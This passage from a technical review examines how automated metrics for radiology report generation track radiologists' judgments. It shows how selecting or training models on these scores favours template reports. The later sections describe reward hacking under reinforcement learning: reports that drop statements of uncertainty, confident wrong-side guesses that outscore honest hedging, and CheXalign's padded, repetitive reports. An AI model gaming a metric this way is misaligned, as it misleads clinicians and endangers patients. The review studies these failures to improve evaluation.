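| RadCliQ | 8 |
| BERTScore | 6 |
| RadGraph | 5 |
| BLEU | 4 |
| ROUGE-L | 2 |

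None of these seven metrics passed a single case on location. RadCliQ passed all three cases on penalising false findings, which GREEN failed. Some of the low totals reflect strict marking. If the radiologists considered two candidates equivalent, a metric had to score them within 0.01 of each other, which is nearly impossible for a metric that responds to wording. Even so, RadCliQ failed 22 of 30 cases that three radiologists agreed on, despite its tau of 0.61 on ReXVal.

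*PETAR* (Maqbool, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from outside chest imaging. It presents a model that describes single lesions, such as a lymph node with unusually high uptake, on PET scans, which show where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. Five nuclear medicine physicians rated 116 pairs of descriptions, one by a physician and one by the model, for anatomical accuracy, interpretation and usefulness. They did not know which description the physician had written, so they could not use it as the answer key for grading the model's.

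GREEN had the highest Spearman correlation with the ratings, at 0.59, ahead of RaTEScore (0.55), BERTScore (0.51), ROUGE (0.47) and BLEU (0.21). The order is much the same as on X-ray and CT reports, even though GREEN was originally trained on chest X-ray reports. One limitation is that the ratings ignored errors in measurements such as lesion size, which the model that wrote the descriptions sometimes made up. The descriptions are also only a sentence or two long, so matching statements about normal findings can do little to raise a score.

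### Radiologists who checked the image

*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether the scores follow how faithfully a report describes the image, because its radiologists looked at the X-rays. For ReXVal, RadEvalExpert, RadPref and MetricEval-BodyCT, the radiologists compared two texts.

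The team used the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma to write ten findings sections for each patient. Two radiologists reviewed the 970 reports for 97 patients, together with the images, the reason for the examination and the original report. For each of 12 categories, such as pleural effusion, bones and foreign material, they judged whether it was relevant to the patient and whether the report got it right, got it wrong or left it out. A report was acceptable if it was correct in every relevant category, even if it made a minor error in an irrelevant one.

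By this standard, 39.4% of the generated reports were acceptable. The radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports, or 31%. This is much higher than the 13.9% rate of unacceptable misses in the emergency study's human reports, but the tests differ. Here one wrong or missing relevant category was enough to fail a report, and the radiologists judged only the findings section, so a problem that the original author mentioned only in the impression may have counted as missing. Even if the true rate is half of 31%, a candidate that agrees perfectly with its reference is often unacceptable.

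The team then compared 14 variants of the metrics with the radiologists' verdicts:

| Metric | Spearman correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| RadCliQ | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.62 |
| RaTEScore | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.39 | 0.18 to 0.57 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.54 |
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
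| CheXbert F1 | -0.13 | -0.34 to 0.09 |

(The remaining six were an older version of RadCliQ, at 0.48, and five versions of FORTE, a keyword-based metric, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.43.)

GREEN's scores were clearly related to what radiologists saw, even though it never receives the image and nearly a third of the references it relied on were unacceptable. Kontogeorgis and colleagues suggest that this is because GREEN, like their own rubric, ignores insignificant errors.

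CheXbert F1 showed no positive relation, which matters because other researchers have used it to decide which generated reports are acceptable. CheXbert similarity, which is based on the same classifier, reached 0.39, so much of the problem probably comes from reducing a report to a few yes-or-no labels, where a single disagreement can change the score greatly. The F1 result applies to scores for individual patients, but papers normally compute CheXbert F1 over a whole test set, where it could still rank models sensibly.

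GREEN's 0.70 is also limited because it compares patients rather than reports on the same patient. Before computing the correlations, the team averaged each metric over a patient's ten reports and compared this average with the share of the ten that were acceptable. The result shows that GREEN tends to be higher for patients on whom MedGemma does well, but not that it can pick out the best of the ten reports, which is what a developer needs when using a metric for selection or training. A metric could get a high correlation just by giving high scores to patients with healthy lungs, whose reports are easier to write. Averaging was still a sound statistical choice, since ten reports on one patient are not independent.

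The sample is also limited because the 97 patients were the ones the radiologists finished in the time available, not a random selection, and all the reports came from one model and one hospital's data.

### A guarantee that depends on the metric

The same study shows what can go wrong when developers use a weak metric to decide which reports are acceptable in conformal prediction. This statistical method gives the doctor a set of candidate reports and guarantees that at least one is acceptable in, say, 70% of cases. Developers calibrate it with a rule for what counts as acceptable, and the guarantee holds only for that rule.

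Kontogeorgis and colleagues calibrated two such methods by counting a report as acceptable if its CheXbert F1 was at least 0.4, then tested them against the radiologists' standard. With a target of 70%, one method produced sets of about five reports, and 67% to 68% of those sets contained a report that was acceptable by that standard. The other method reached 75% to 76%, but its sets held nearly all ten reports, so the doctor would have gained almost nothing. When the team raised the F1 threshold to 0.6, neither method could produce usable sets for the 70% target.

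The 67% is weak evidence for CheXbert F1, even though it looks close to the target. Since 39.4% of all the reports were acceptable, a set of five will often contain an acceptable one by chance.

In one setting, a method returned all ten reports that MedGemma had written for each patient, and 77% of these sets contained an acceptable report. Even a perfect metric could not have selected an acceptable report for the other 23% of patients, because MedGemma had not written one.

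### What a high tau can hide

A benchmark can only expose a metric's faults if its reports contain the errors that the metric misses. Corbière and colleagues tested a version of RadMatch that counted only the reference findings that the candidate report missed or got wrong, and ignored everything the candidate added. Its tau on ReXVal was 0.73, against 0.79 for the full version. A metric can therefore ignore unsupported findings and still score higher than GREEN (0.63) and CRIMSON (0.65) on the field's standard test.

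MetricEval-BodyCT has the opposite weakness, since unsupported findings make up 57% of its errors and omissions only 9%. RadMatch's tau was 0.63 for the number of unsupported findings but 0.08 for the number of omissions. CRIMSON's values were 0.44 and 0.11, respectively. Two radiologists agreed at 0.66 on the number of omissions. Low values for omissions are partly expected, because these figures compare an overall score with the count for one type of error, and omissions varied between candidates in only 33 of the 100 studies. Still, a good overall tau on this benchmark is weak evidence that a metric detects omissions.

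Radiologists who compare only the text of the generated report with the reference count a real finding as an error if the reference omits it. Metrics do the same, and this agreement raises tau even though both are wrong about the patient.

Disagreement between radiologists limits what any correlation with their error counts can prove. *ReEvalMed* compared the six ReXVal readers' counts for each type of error. For significant unsupported findings, the average correlation between two readers was between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on which metric was used to select the candidate reports. For insignificant errors, it was often close to zero. The paper concludes that a high correlation with these counts is not enough to show that a metric is clinically reliable. It also notes that the radiologists recorded no reasons, so nobody can check why one of them considered an error significant.

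This criticism is right about individual judgments, but it isn't a reason to dismiss ReXVal's totals. Averaging over six readers cancels much of their disagreement, and differences over how to classify an error disappear when the categories are added up. That is how the readers' agreement on total errors could reach a tau of 0.81. The criticism is stronger for scores that depend on clinical significance, because the readers agree less about it.

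Finally, all these correlations describe reports that nobody had written in order to score well on the metric under test. ReXVal is a partial exception, since the team chose each candidate because it had the best score on one metric. Baharoon and colleagues give results for each group of 50 candidates separately, so one can check whether a metric does worse on the reports it picked itself:

| Metric | Tau on its own picks | Tau on the other metrics' picks |
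|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.64 |
| BLEU | 0.52 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.46 | 0.18 to 0.30 |

(These values are for significant errors, and CheXbert similarity, not CheXbert F1, picked the last group.)

There is no sign of a collapse, and BLEU even did best on the reports it was used to select. But this was a mild form of optimization. The search could only return impressions that radiologists had written for real patients, so it could not find repetition, strings of keywords or other text that exploits a metric's formula. Each group also has just one candidate per patient, so the correlations show that patients with a closer match in the archive tended to get a report with fewer errors, not that raising the score of one patient's report would remove errors from it.

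## Why a typical report can win when models are chosen by score

When a model is unsure what an image shows, the report that scores best on average is often a typical one, which resembles many references without fitting any particular patient. A developer who picks the model with the highest average score can therefore end up with one that writes such reports.

### Maximizing the expected score

A model never knows exactly what the reference report will contain. Given an image x, several references r are possible, each with some probability P(r | x). If s(y, r) is the score of candidate y against reference r, the best candidate is the one with the highest average score over all the references that a radiologist might have written:

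$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\; s(y, r)$$

Statisticians call this rule minimum Bayes risk. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes it as choosing the output with the lowest expected error instead of the most probable one. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) points out that if the score measures similarity, the rule picks the most central text in a set.

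The running example shows how this affects reports that express uncertainty. Suppose a model can identify a small effusion with certainty but cannot determine which side it is on, and the reference report is equally likely to have "left" or "right". The model's report can name a side, omit the side, or state that the side is uncertain. All three candidates continue with "No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal."

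| First sentence of the candidate | ROUGE-L if the effusion is on the left | ROUGE-L if it is on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small left pleural effusion." | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| "Small pleural effusion." | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| "Small pleural effusion of uncertain side." | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

The confident guess scores highest, although it sends the doctor to the wrong side of the chest half the time. Leaving the side out barely lowers the score. The statement of doubt scores lowest because "of uncertain side" adds three words that are not in the reference, even though those words would prompt a doctor to look again.

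Language-model judges do not always share this fault. Under GREEN, naming a side averages 0.83. The honest version, which names no side, scores 1.00 if the judge accepts it as a match and 0.67 if the judge treats the missing side as a significant error. But RadMatch can also penalise hedging. Its rules mark a candidate as incorrect if it hedges about a finding in the most urgent class, and in the padding test most of the hedged findings that had no counterpart in the reference also counted as errors. A model that writes "possible" before an urgent finding can therefore be penalised whether or not the finding is present, while a flat assertion is sometimes right.

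In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about language models in general. They compare models to students who guess on a hard exam and argue that most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

### When the image gives no information

If a model gets no information from the image, P(r | x) is the same for every patient, so the same report has the highest expected score for all of them. Suppose that 70% of references are candidate B, the normal template, and that the other 30% describe a small effusion, half of them on the left and half on the right. Giving every patient the report "Small left pleural effusion" averages 0.87 on ROUGE-L. Giving every patient the normal template scores higher, averaging 0.95, even though it misses every effusion.

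The same arithmetic shows when a model should report an effusion to maximise its expected score. If the patient has no effusion, reporting one lowers the score by 0.158. If the patient has one but it is equally likely to be on either side, reporting it raises the score by 0.108 on average. The model should therefore report an effusion only if its probability is above 0.158/(0.158 + 0.108), or 59%. If the side were certain, the threshold would be 50%. Uncertainty about a detail therefore raises how probable a finding must be before reporting it improves the score.

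Which report counts as typical depends on the metric. Label F1 rewards over-calling, while ROUGE-L in this example favours the opposite. If 40% of references described an effusion, a model without image information would score higher on ROUGE-L by denying an effusion in every report, but higher on F1 for that label by asserting one in every report.

### Picking the report that agrees with the others

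Researchers can apply the rule directly by having a model write many reports for one image, using these as stand-ins for the possible references, and keeping the one that agrees best with the rest. *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 32 reports per image and measured agreement by shared words. It compared the selected reports with the model's default output, produced by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step.

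| Score | IU-Xray, default | IU-Xray, most central | MIMIC-CXR, default | MIMIC-CXR, most central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.573 | 0.599 | 0.487 | 0.498 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.312 | 0.396 | 0.315 | 0.338 |
| CheXbert micro F1, 5 labels | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.573 | 0.578 |
| CheXbert macro F1, 14 labels | 0.102 | 0.054 | 0.353 | 0.373 |

On IU-Xray, GREEN and RadGraph F1 both rose while the selected reports stopped identifying any of the five conditions correctly. An F1 of 0.76 on one label and zero on the other thirteen would produce the macro F1 of 0.054, so the model was probably getting credit only for No Finding. The default reports were already poor at the five conditions, but the pool contained better ones. A different rule, which also used image features, chose reports from the same pool with a five-label F1 of 0.267. Their GREEN score was 0.537, lower than the default's, so a developer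 who trusted GREEN would have rejected that rule.

On MIMIC-CXR every score in the table improved. Its patients are sicker, so a model's reports for one patient probably agree on real abnormalities more often, and the central report then includes them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *CCS* that consensus can help. They chose among eight reports for each MIMIC-CXR image by comparing numerical summaries of the texts, produced by a network trained on X-rays and their reports. Compared with a single sampled report, this raised five-label CheXbert F1 from 0.504 to 0.537 and RadGraph F1 from 0.199 to 0.213. A rival method based on plain text similarity had the best ROUGE-L but a slightly lower 14-label F1 than the single report. Neither method uses the patient's image to choose a report, so both can only amplify what the model already tends to write.

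Zhao and colleagues also tested a different measure of agreement on 13 versions of report generators. On MIMIC-CXR, selecting by RadGraph agreement instead of CheXbert agreement raised RadGraph F1 by 0.043 on average and lowered the label F1 scores by 0.022 to 0.033. In another test, they dropped the candidate reports and let a program choose any list of findings to raise macro F1. As the theory of F1 predicts, this led to over-calling. On IU-Xray, the average list grew from 1.1 findings to 9.8, and only 3% to 9% of the added findings were correct. Macro F1 still rose by 0.044, while micro F1 fell by 0.221.

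### Template collapse in chest CT

Typical reports can take over without anyone deliberately applying the rule. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four published models on CT-RATE and found that the models tended towards stock reports, a tendency the researchers call template collapse. They compared these models with their own, CLarGen, which detects findings in a separate step before writing the report. In the table, label F1 is a macro average over 18 findings, and rare-finding recall is the average recall for the least common quarter of those findings.

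| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Label F1 | Rare-finding recall | Share of cases with the model's most common report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 0.277 | 0.382 | 0.189 | 0.035 | 28.9% |
| Reg2RG | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.185 | 0.088 | 0.3% |
| SAMF | 0.269 | 0.388 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 20.8% |
| HULU-Med | 0.239 | 0.340 | 0.194 | 0.058 | 0.7% |
| CLarGen | 0.208 | 0.298 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 1.8% |

A developer choosing by BLEU would pick CT-CHAT. One choosing by ROUGE-L would pick SAMF, which has the lowest label F1 and never reported a rare finding correctly. CLarGen has by far the highest label F1 but the lowest BLEU.

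CT-CHAT gave 452 of the 1,564 patients the same report, which describes an entirely normal chest. The radiologists' most common report was shared by 13 patients. Six different texts made up 80% of SAMF's output, while it took 1,204 to cover the same share of the radiologists' reports. Some of the patients with a stock report were healthy, so these shares are not error rates. The recall figures are better evidence of harm. Of 112 patients with fluid around the heart, CT-CHAT reported it in about one, and SAMF and Reg2RG reported it in none.

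A model can vary its wording and still miss what is in the scan. Reg2RG and HULU-Med hardly ever repeated a whole report, but their label F1 was no better than CT-CHAT's.

Across the five models, BLEU-4 and label F1 had a correlation of -0.78, but this is weak evidence by itself because there are only five points and CLarGen lies far from the rest. Part of CLarGen's lead in F1 may come from a greater tendency to report findings, since F1 favours models that assert doubtful ones. Its precision was 0.405, below CT-CHAT's 0.493, and on the CT-RATE validation set it asserted 5.25 findings per scan when the references contained 3.43. But that tendency alone would not produce a recall of 0.628 on rare findings at that precision, and the gap to CT-CHAT stayed between 0.28 and 0.32 when three other language models extracted the labels instead.

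Lack of information in the images does not explain the collapse either, because the report generator received information that did not reach its text. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of three image encoders, the networks that turn a scan into numbers. The classifiers' F1 rose from 0.385 with the weakest encoder to 0.512 with the strongest. When a conventional report generator used the same encoders, its F1 stayed between 0.184 and 0.193.

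Supervised fine-tuning probably contributes to this. Most words in a reference report are stock phrases, so a model can predict most of them well without the scan. Greedy decoding can then remove the influence the scan still has on the report. If a model gives a sentence about a nodule a 30% chance and the usual normal sentence a 70% chance, it outputs the normal sentence every time.

### One fixed report for every patient

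The simplest way to check whether a model gains anything from the image is to compare its reports with one that ignores the image. In *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation perform no better than unconditioned baselines*, Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021) searched the training reports for the single text that would score best if given to every patient. On IU-Xray, the text chosen for BLEU-4 scored 0.124, while the two neural networks they trained for the same test scored 0.104 and 0.096. The text also matched the references' condition labels more accurately, at 0.891 against 0.877 and 0.860.

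A second baseline strung together the most frequent words and word pairs. Babar and colleagues call its output ungrammatical and meaningless, but its BLEU-1 was 0.491, compared with 0.333 and 0.360 for the networks. The networks usually did better on ROUGE and on CIDEr-D, which gives less weight to phrases found in every report.

Babar and colleagues also shuffled each network's reports among the patients. If a network used the images well, its reports should have fitted the wrong patients much worse. Label accuracy fell from 0.870 to 0.862 for one network and from 0.863 to 0.854 for another, and it did not fall for a third. Accuracy can stay high after shuffling partly because it counts a condition as correct when the generated and reference reports both leave it out. Even so, the metrics showed little benefit from these networks' use of the images.

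That result came from an earlier generation of models and a small test set. Corbière and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with current models and RadMatch's count of clinically significant errors. For each collection, they assembled a normal template from the training reports, usually the most frequent normal text, and used it as the report for every test patient. They also scored an empty report, which misses every significant finding in the reference.

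| Test set | Empty report, errors | Normal template, errors | Best model, errors | Models statistically better than the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray (chest X-ray) | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0 of 10 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | 2.86 | 2.53 | 2.08 | 3 of 10 |
| CheXpert Plus (chest X-ray) | 3.16 | 2.98 | 2.19 | 3 of 10 |
| CT-RATE (chest CT) | 2.09 | 2.11 | 1.67 | 2 of 11 |
| CTRG-Chest (chest CT) | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.63 | 0 of 10 |
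| AMOS-MM (abdominal CT) | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.79 | 0 of 10 |
| Merlin-CT (abdominal CT) | 5.40 | 5.34 | 5.38 | 0 of 10 |

The best chest X-ray models now clearly beat the template on MIMIC-CXR, so the 2021 finding no longer holds for them. On CT, however, 38 of 41 combinations of model and test set were statistically worse than the template, one was level with it and two were better. All 27 combinations in which the model had not trained on the test collection were worse, but so were 11 of the 14 in which it had.

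### Is it only because many patients are healthy?

A template report of normal findings might score well simply because many patients in the test set are healthy. This is largely true of IU-Xray, whose reference reports average 0.65 significant findings, half of which are important statements that something is absent. The template makes so few errors on this dataset that a better model has little room to improve on it.

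In Merlin-CT, by contrast, the references average 5.4 significant findings, and the template misses nearly all of them. The template still does as well as the best model, and an empty report does almost as well. The template succeeds there because it contains no false claims, not because the patients are healthy. The best model, nnFoundationViT, reduced the misses from 5.34 to 4.07 per report but added 1.31 unsupported or wrong claims, which cancelled the gain.

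Babar and colleagues' results also suggest that a fixed report doesn't win only because most reports are normal. About 70% of their IU-Xray reports were normal, so they scored the abnormal ones separately. On these, the fixed report they had chosen for BLEU-4 scored 0.112 on that metric, compared with 0.062, 0.080 and 0.109 for the three networks. Reports on sick patients still consist largely of normal sentences, which a template can match.

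The CT result depends on counting an unsupported claim as heavily as a miss. If an unsupported claim counts half as much as a miss, 7 of the 41 combinations beat the template, and if it counts a quarter as much, 13 do. A radiologist who finds it easier to delete a false sentence than to notice a missing one might reasonably prefer nnFoundationViT's draft to a template.

Some of the unsupported claims could also be real findings that the reference omitted. The best model would match the template if 43% of its unsupported claims on CTRG-Chest, and 69% on AMOS-MM, were not counted as errors. About half as many would be enough if they were real findings, because the template would have missed them too. That seems a lot for AMOS-MM but possible for CTRG-Chest, whose reports are machine translations. On Merlin-CT, 3% would be enough, so the model and the template are effectively tied there.

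### What a leaderboard rewards

Corbière and colleagues also ranked the template with the older metrics. On CT-RATE, it came first, ahead of 11 models, by each of ROUGE-L, BERTScore, RadGraph F1, RadCliQ and GREEN. It came last by label F1 and third by RadMatch's error count.

ROUGE-L also ranked the models themselves badly. NV-Reason-CT made the fewest significant errors (1.67 per report) but came eighth, with a ROUGE-L of 0.250 against the template's 0.448. BTB3D made more than twice as many errors (3.86) but came sixth, so a team choosing between the two by ROUGE-L would have picked BTB3D.

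These results are for CT, and the risk is smaller where models can read the images better. On MIMIC-CXR, ROUGE-L ranked the template seventh of 11, behind all three models that made significantly fewer errors. Public leaderboards so far mostly cover chest X-rays. The best known is probably *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which launched with 16 models and eight metrics. It ranks models by RadCliQ by default, so a model can rise by reading images more accurately or by matching the hospital's style more closely.

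Including a row for a fixed template report in results tables would help readers tell how much of a score requires the image. Corbière and colleagues recommend publishing the template's error count for every test set. Without that count, readers could mistake 0.4 errors per report for an excellent score when the template gets 0.38.

Benchmarks that ask questions about chest X-rays have the same weakness. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a small text-only model trained on a benchmark's public questions with the images removed. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model tested. The comparison was uneven because the model had trained on that benchmark's style of question, but it had no access to the X-rays. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced X-rays with ones that had the opposite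 answer. Four systems that did use the image still repeated about half of the answers that had been correct for the original X-rays. Writing a report is harder than answering yes or no, so these figures do not carry over directly, but they show that a high rank is poor evidence of image use.

### Choosing a checkpoint or a setting

Developers also use scores privately, to choose among the versions of a model, called checkpoints, that they save during training. They usually keep the one that scores best on a validation set. Wording can affect that score more than reading the image correctly does. In the imaginary hospital described earlier, 70% of references are normal and 30% describe an effusion. One checkpoint produces the normal template for every patient and averages 0.95 on ROUGE-L. Another identifies every effusion and its side correctly, but writes "No pneumothorax is seen. The heart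 size is normal." Its three extra words lower its average to 0.86, so the developer keeps the first checkpoint, even though it misses every effusion. Real references vary more in wording, which would lower the template's score but would also affect the second checkpoint's.

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues compared four versions of their own system that gave the language model different inputs. Choosing by BLEU would have led to a different version than choosing by label F1. The version that received only the image had the best BLEU (0.329) and the worst F1 (0.294), while the version that received a list of detected findings and some similar reports had a BLEU of 0.210 and an F1 of 0.497.

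The decoding setting, which controls how a trained model picks its words, raises the same problem. In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) ran one chest X-ray model on 2,000 patients with several settings and counted the distinct reports.

| Setting | Distinct reports | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (most probable word each time) | 0.3% | 0.29 | 0.78 |
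| Beam search (keeps the four likeliest texts as it writes) | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Cautious random sampling | 36.3% | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Freer random sampling | 97.1% | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Radiologists' reports | 82.5% | – | – |

Greedy decoding produced about six different reports for 2,000 patients, and beam search produced about ten. Yet these two settings scored best on ROUGE-L and BERTScore, so a developer who used either metric to choose a setting would have picked one that repeated the same few reports across patients.

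No clinician checked whether the more varied reports were more accurate, and random sampling also introduced associations between diseases and the patient's sex that the references did not contain. Variety alone doesn't show accuracy, since a set of radiologists' reports would be just as varied if each report were matched to the wrong patient. The size of the effect depends on the model. With LLaVA-Rad, another chest X-ray model, more random sampling doubled the share of distinct reports from 45.7% to 91.1% and changed the similarity scores by no more than 2%.

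## What happens when a score becomes the training reward

Reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, whereas selecting reports by score only chooses among texts it already writes. Training uses the score as the reward, so any wording that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it describes the image better. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure.

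### From copying references to raising a score

Most report generators begin with supervised fine-tuning, which minimises this loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here x is the image and w_t is word number t of the reference report. The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to each word the radiologist wrote. Every word has equal weight, so a mistake about "left" raises the loss no more than an equally confident mistake about "the". The model only ever continues the radiologist's text, so this stage never scores a complete report written by the model.

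Reinforcement learning adds a loop that does judge complete reports:

1. The model writes several reports for the same image, choosing words at random according to its own probabilities, so the reports differ.
2. A metric scores each one against the reference report.
3. The training algorithm compares the scores.
4. It adjusts the model so that the words of high-scoring reports become likelier and those of low-scoring reports less likely.

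The loop then repeats with the adjusted model and other images. The image is used only in the first step, because the metric compares two texts. A model can therefore raise its reward by reading the image more accurately or by writing more like the radiologists, and the reward does not show which it did.

### The group-relative advantage

Most recent systems do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from 2024 that researchers first used for mathematical reasoning. It converts each report's reward R into an advantage A, which measures how far the report is above or below the average of its group of G reports:

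$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the model samples the four candidates of the running example for one X-ray, and GREEN is the reward. The scores are 1.00, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.137. Candidate A's advantage is (1.00 − 0.77)/0.137, or about 1.68. A positive advantage makes a report likelier and a negative one makes it less likely. The table repeats the calculation for three other rewards, using the scores from earlier sections:

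| Sampled report | ROUGE-L | RadGraph F1 (simple) | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | Clinician's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, faithful paraphrase | -1.72 | -1.66 | +0.82 | +1.68 | Accept |
| B, normal template | +0.50 | +0.14 | -1.63 | -0.76 | Reject |
| C, wrong side | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.82 | -0.76 | Reject |
| D, invented finding | +0.46 | +0.57 | 0.00 | -0.15 | Reject |

With ROUGE-L or RadGraph F1 as the reward, this training step would make the only true report less likely and the one that names the wrong side more likely. CheXbert F1 would reinforce both equally, and only GREEN would favour the true report over the others.

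Even with GREEN, the result depends on which reports the model samples. If the group had contained only B, C and D, the report with the invented pneumonia would have had an advantage of +1.41, almost as much as the true report gets in the table. It scores only 0.08 more than the other two, but dividing by the group's small standard deviation turns this gap into a large advantage. If all the reports in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that image.

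### Limits on drift

GRPO restrains the model in two ways. For each word of a sampled report, training tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big) - \beta D, \qquad D = \frac{\pi_0}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_0}{\pi} - 1$$

The ratio ρ is the word's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the report. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio much further than ε, typically 0.2, from 1 before the model samples new reports. The second term penalises drift from the starting model, which usually comes from supervised fine-tuning. Here π is the word's current probability and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. D is 0 if the two are equal, 0.19 if the word has become twice as likely, and 1.40 if it has become ten times as likely.

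The weight β sets the size of the penalty. At β = 0.01, a tenfold change adds a penalty of 0.014, which is very small compared with advantages of around 1. Guo and colleagues let β vary between 0.05 and 0.12 on MIMIC-CXR, so the penalty for the same change was between 0.07 and 0.17. When they removed the penalty, the average reward fell towards zero early in training. The penalty therefore protects against breakdown, but it also limits useful changes.

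### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the group with a pair. The starting model writes several reports for an image, and the metric picks the best (the chosen report, c) and the worst (the rejected report, r). Training then minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_0(c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(r)}{\pi_0(r)}\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and π and π₀ are now the probabilities of whole reports. The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.63 once the chosen report has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. Because the formula measures change relative to the starting model, it contains its own brake on drift.

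DPO takes less compute than GRPO because it can reuse one fixed set of report pairs, while GRPO has to write and score new reports throughout training. But DPO doesn't take into account how far apart the two scores are, so a pair whose scores differ by 0.01 counts as much as one whose scores differ by 0.5. Any mistakes in the metric also carry over into the training pairs. In the running example, ranking by ROUGE-L would label the wrong-side report as preferred and the faithful paraphrase as rejected.

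### Early rewards, from overlap to entities

Before GRPO, most work on reinforcement learning for X-ray reports used self-critical sequence training, a 2017 method for captioning photographs. The model samples one report, and training multiplies the update by the difference between that report's reward and the reward of a baseline report from the same model. Guo and colleagues point out that sampling only one report per image makes the updates noisy and explores few alternatives.

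Word-overlap scores were among the first rewards. Qin and Song's system, published in 2022, used BLEU-4 as its reward and has the lowest label F1 (0.292) in Guo and colleagues' comparison of 17 systems on MIMIC-CXR. Guo and colleagues' own system has the highest (0.506), and it also used BLEU-4 as its reward. The starting model and the training method evidently matter a great deal, so one system's result is weak evidence about its reward in general.

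In 2021, Miura and colleagues introduced two rewards for factual accuracy. The first extracts medical terms from the generated and reference reports and computes an F1 score on the two lists. The second also uses a language model to check whether the sentence containing a term contradicts the most similar sentence in the other report. If it does, the term does not count as a match. In a comparison by Delbrouck and colleagues, either reward raised CheXbert F1 on five labels from 0.447 to 0.567. BLEU-4 fell slightly, from 0.115 to 0.111 or 0.114, so a developer who judged the models by BLEU would have seen no benefit.

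Delbrouck and colleagues then used RadGraph F1 as the reward in 2022. To preserve the model's grammar, they gave RadGraph F1 and BERTScore a weight of 0.495 each and the ordinary next-word loss a weight of 0.01. They trained a separate model for each version of RadGraph F1:

| Reward | CheXbert F1, 5 labels | BLEU-4 | RadGraph, simple | RadGraph, partial | RadGraph, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
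| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 0.448 | 0.105 | 0.230 | 0.202 | 0.153 |
| Simple | 0.594 | 0.114 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.215 |
| Partial | 0.622 | 0.114 | 0.371 | 0.347 | 0.235 |
| Complete | 0.514 | 0.116 | 0.354 | 0.316 | 0.238 |

All three rewards improved every score in the table. The complete version, which checks the most detail, improved CheXbert F1 the least. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that it is too strict. Only 20.4% of the relations generated by the model trained with it matched the reference completely, so most earned no credit even if they were partly right. The partial version gave credit for 38.7% of the relations its own model generated.

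The gains from the partial version do not seem to come merely from reporting findings too readily, because precision rose along with recall. For words that describe a finding as present, recall rose from 15.7% to 29.8% and precision from 26.6% to 33.6%. Two radiologists compared this model's reports with those from Miura and colleagues' model on up to a hundred X-rays, and on average preferred the newer model. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not test whether such training helps.

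The same model almost stopped expressing uncertainty. Before reinforcement learning, it matched 3.0% of the uncertain observations in the references, and afterwards it matched none. For 30% of the words that the references marked as uncertain, it stated definitely that the finding was present or absent. This is what one would expect from a score that gives no credit for "possible pneumonia" when the reference states pneumonia as a fact.

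### CheXalign: longer reports from a GREEN reward

*CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO and four related methods to CheXagent, a chest X-ray model with 8 billion parameters. CheXagent wrote four reports for each of 80,000 MIMIC-CXR examples, and either GREEN or BERTScore determined the best and the worst, without input from a radiologist.

The team trained with several settings and at first kept the ones with the highest GREEN score on a validation set. They therefore used GREEN both to create the pairs and to choose the settings. Under DPO, the average report grew from 56 words to 140, although the radiologists' reports averaged 58. The other four methods gave averages between 63 and 111 words. When the team read the reports, they found that most of the extra text repeated or reworded earlier statements.

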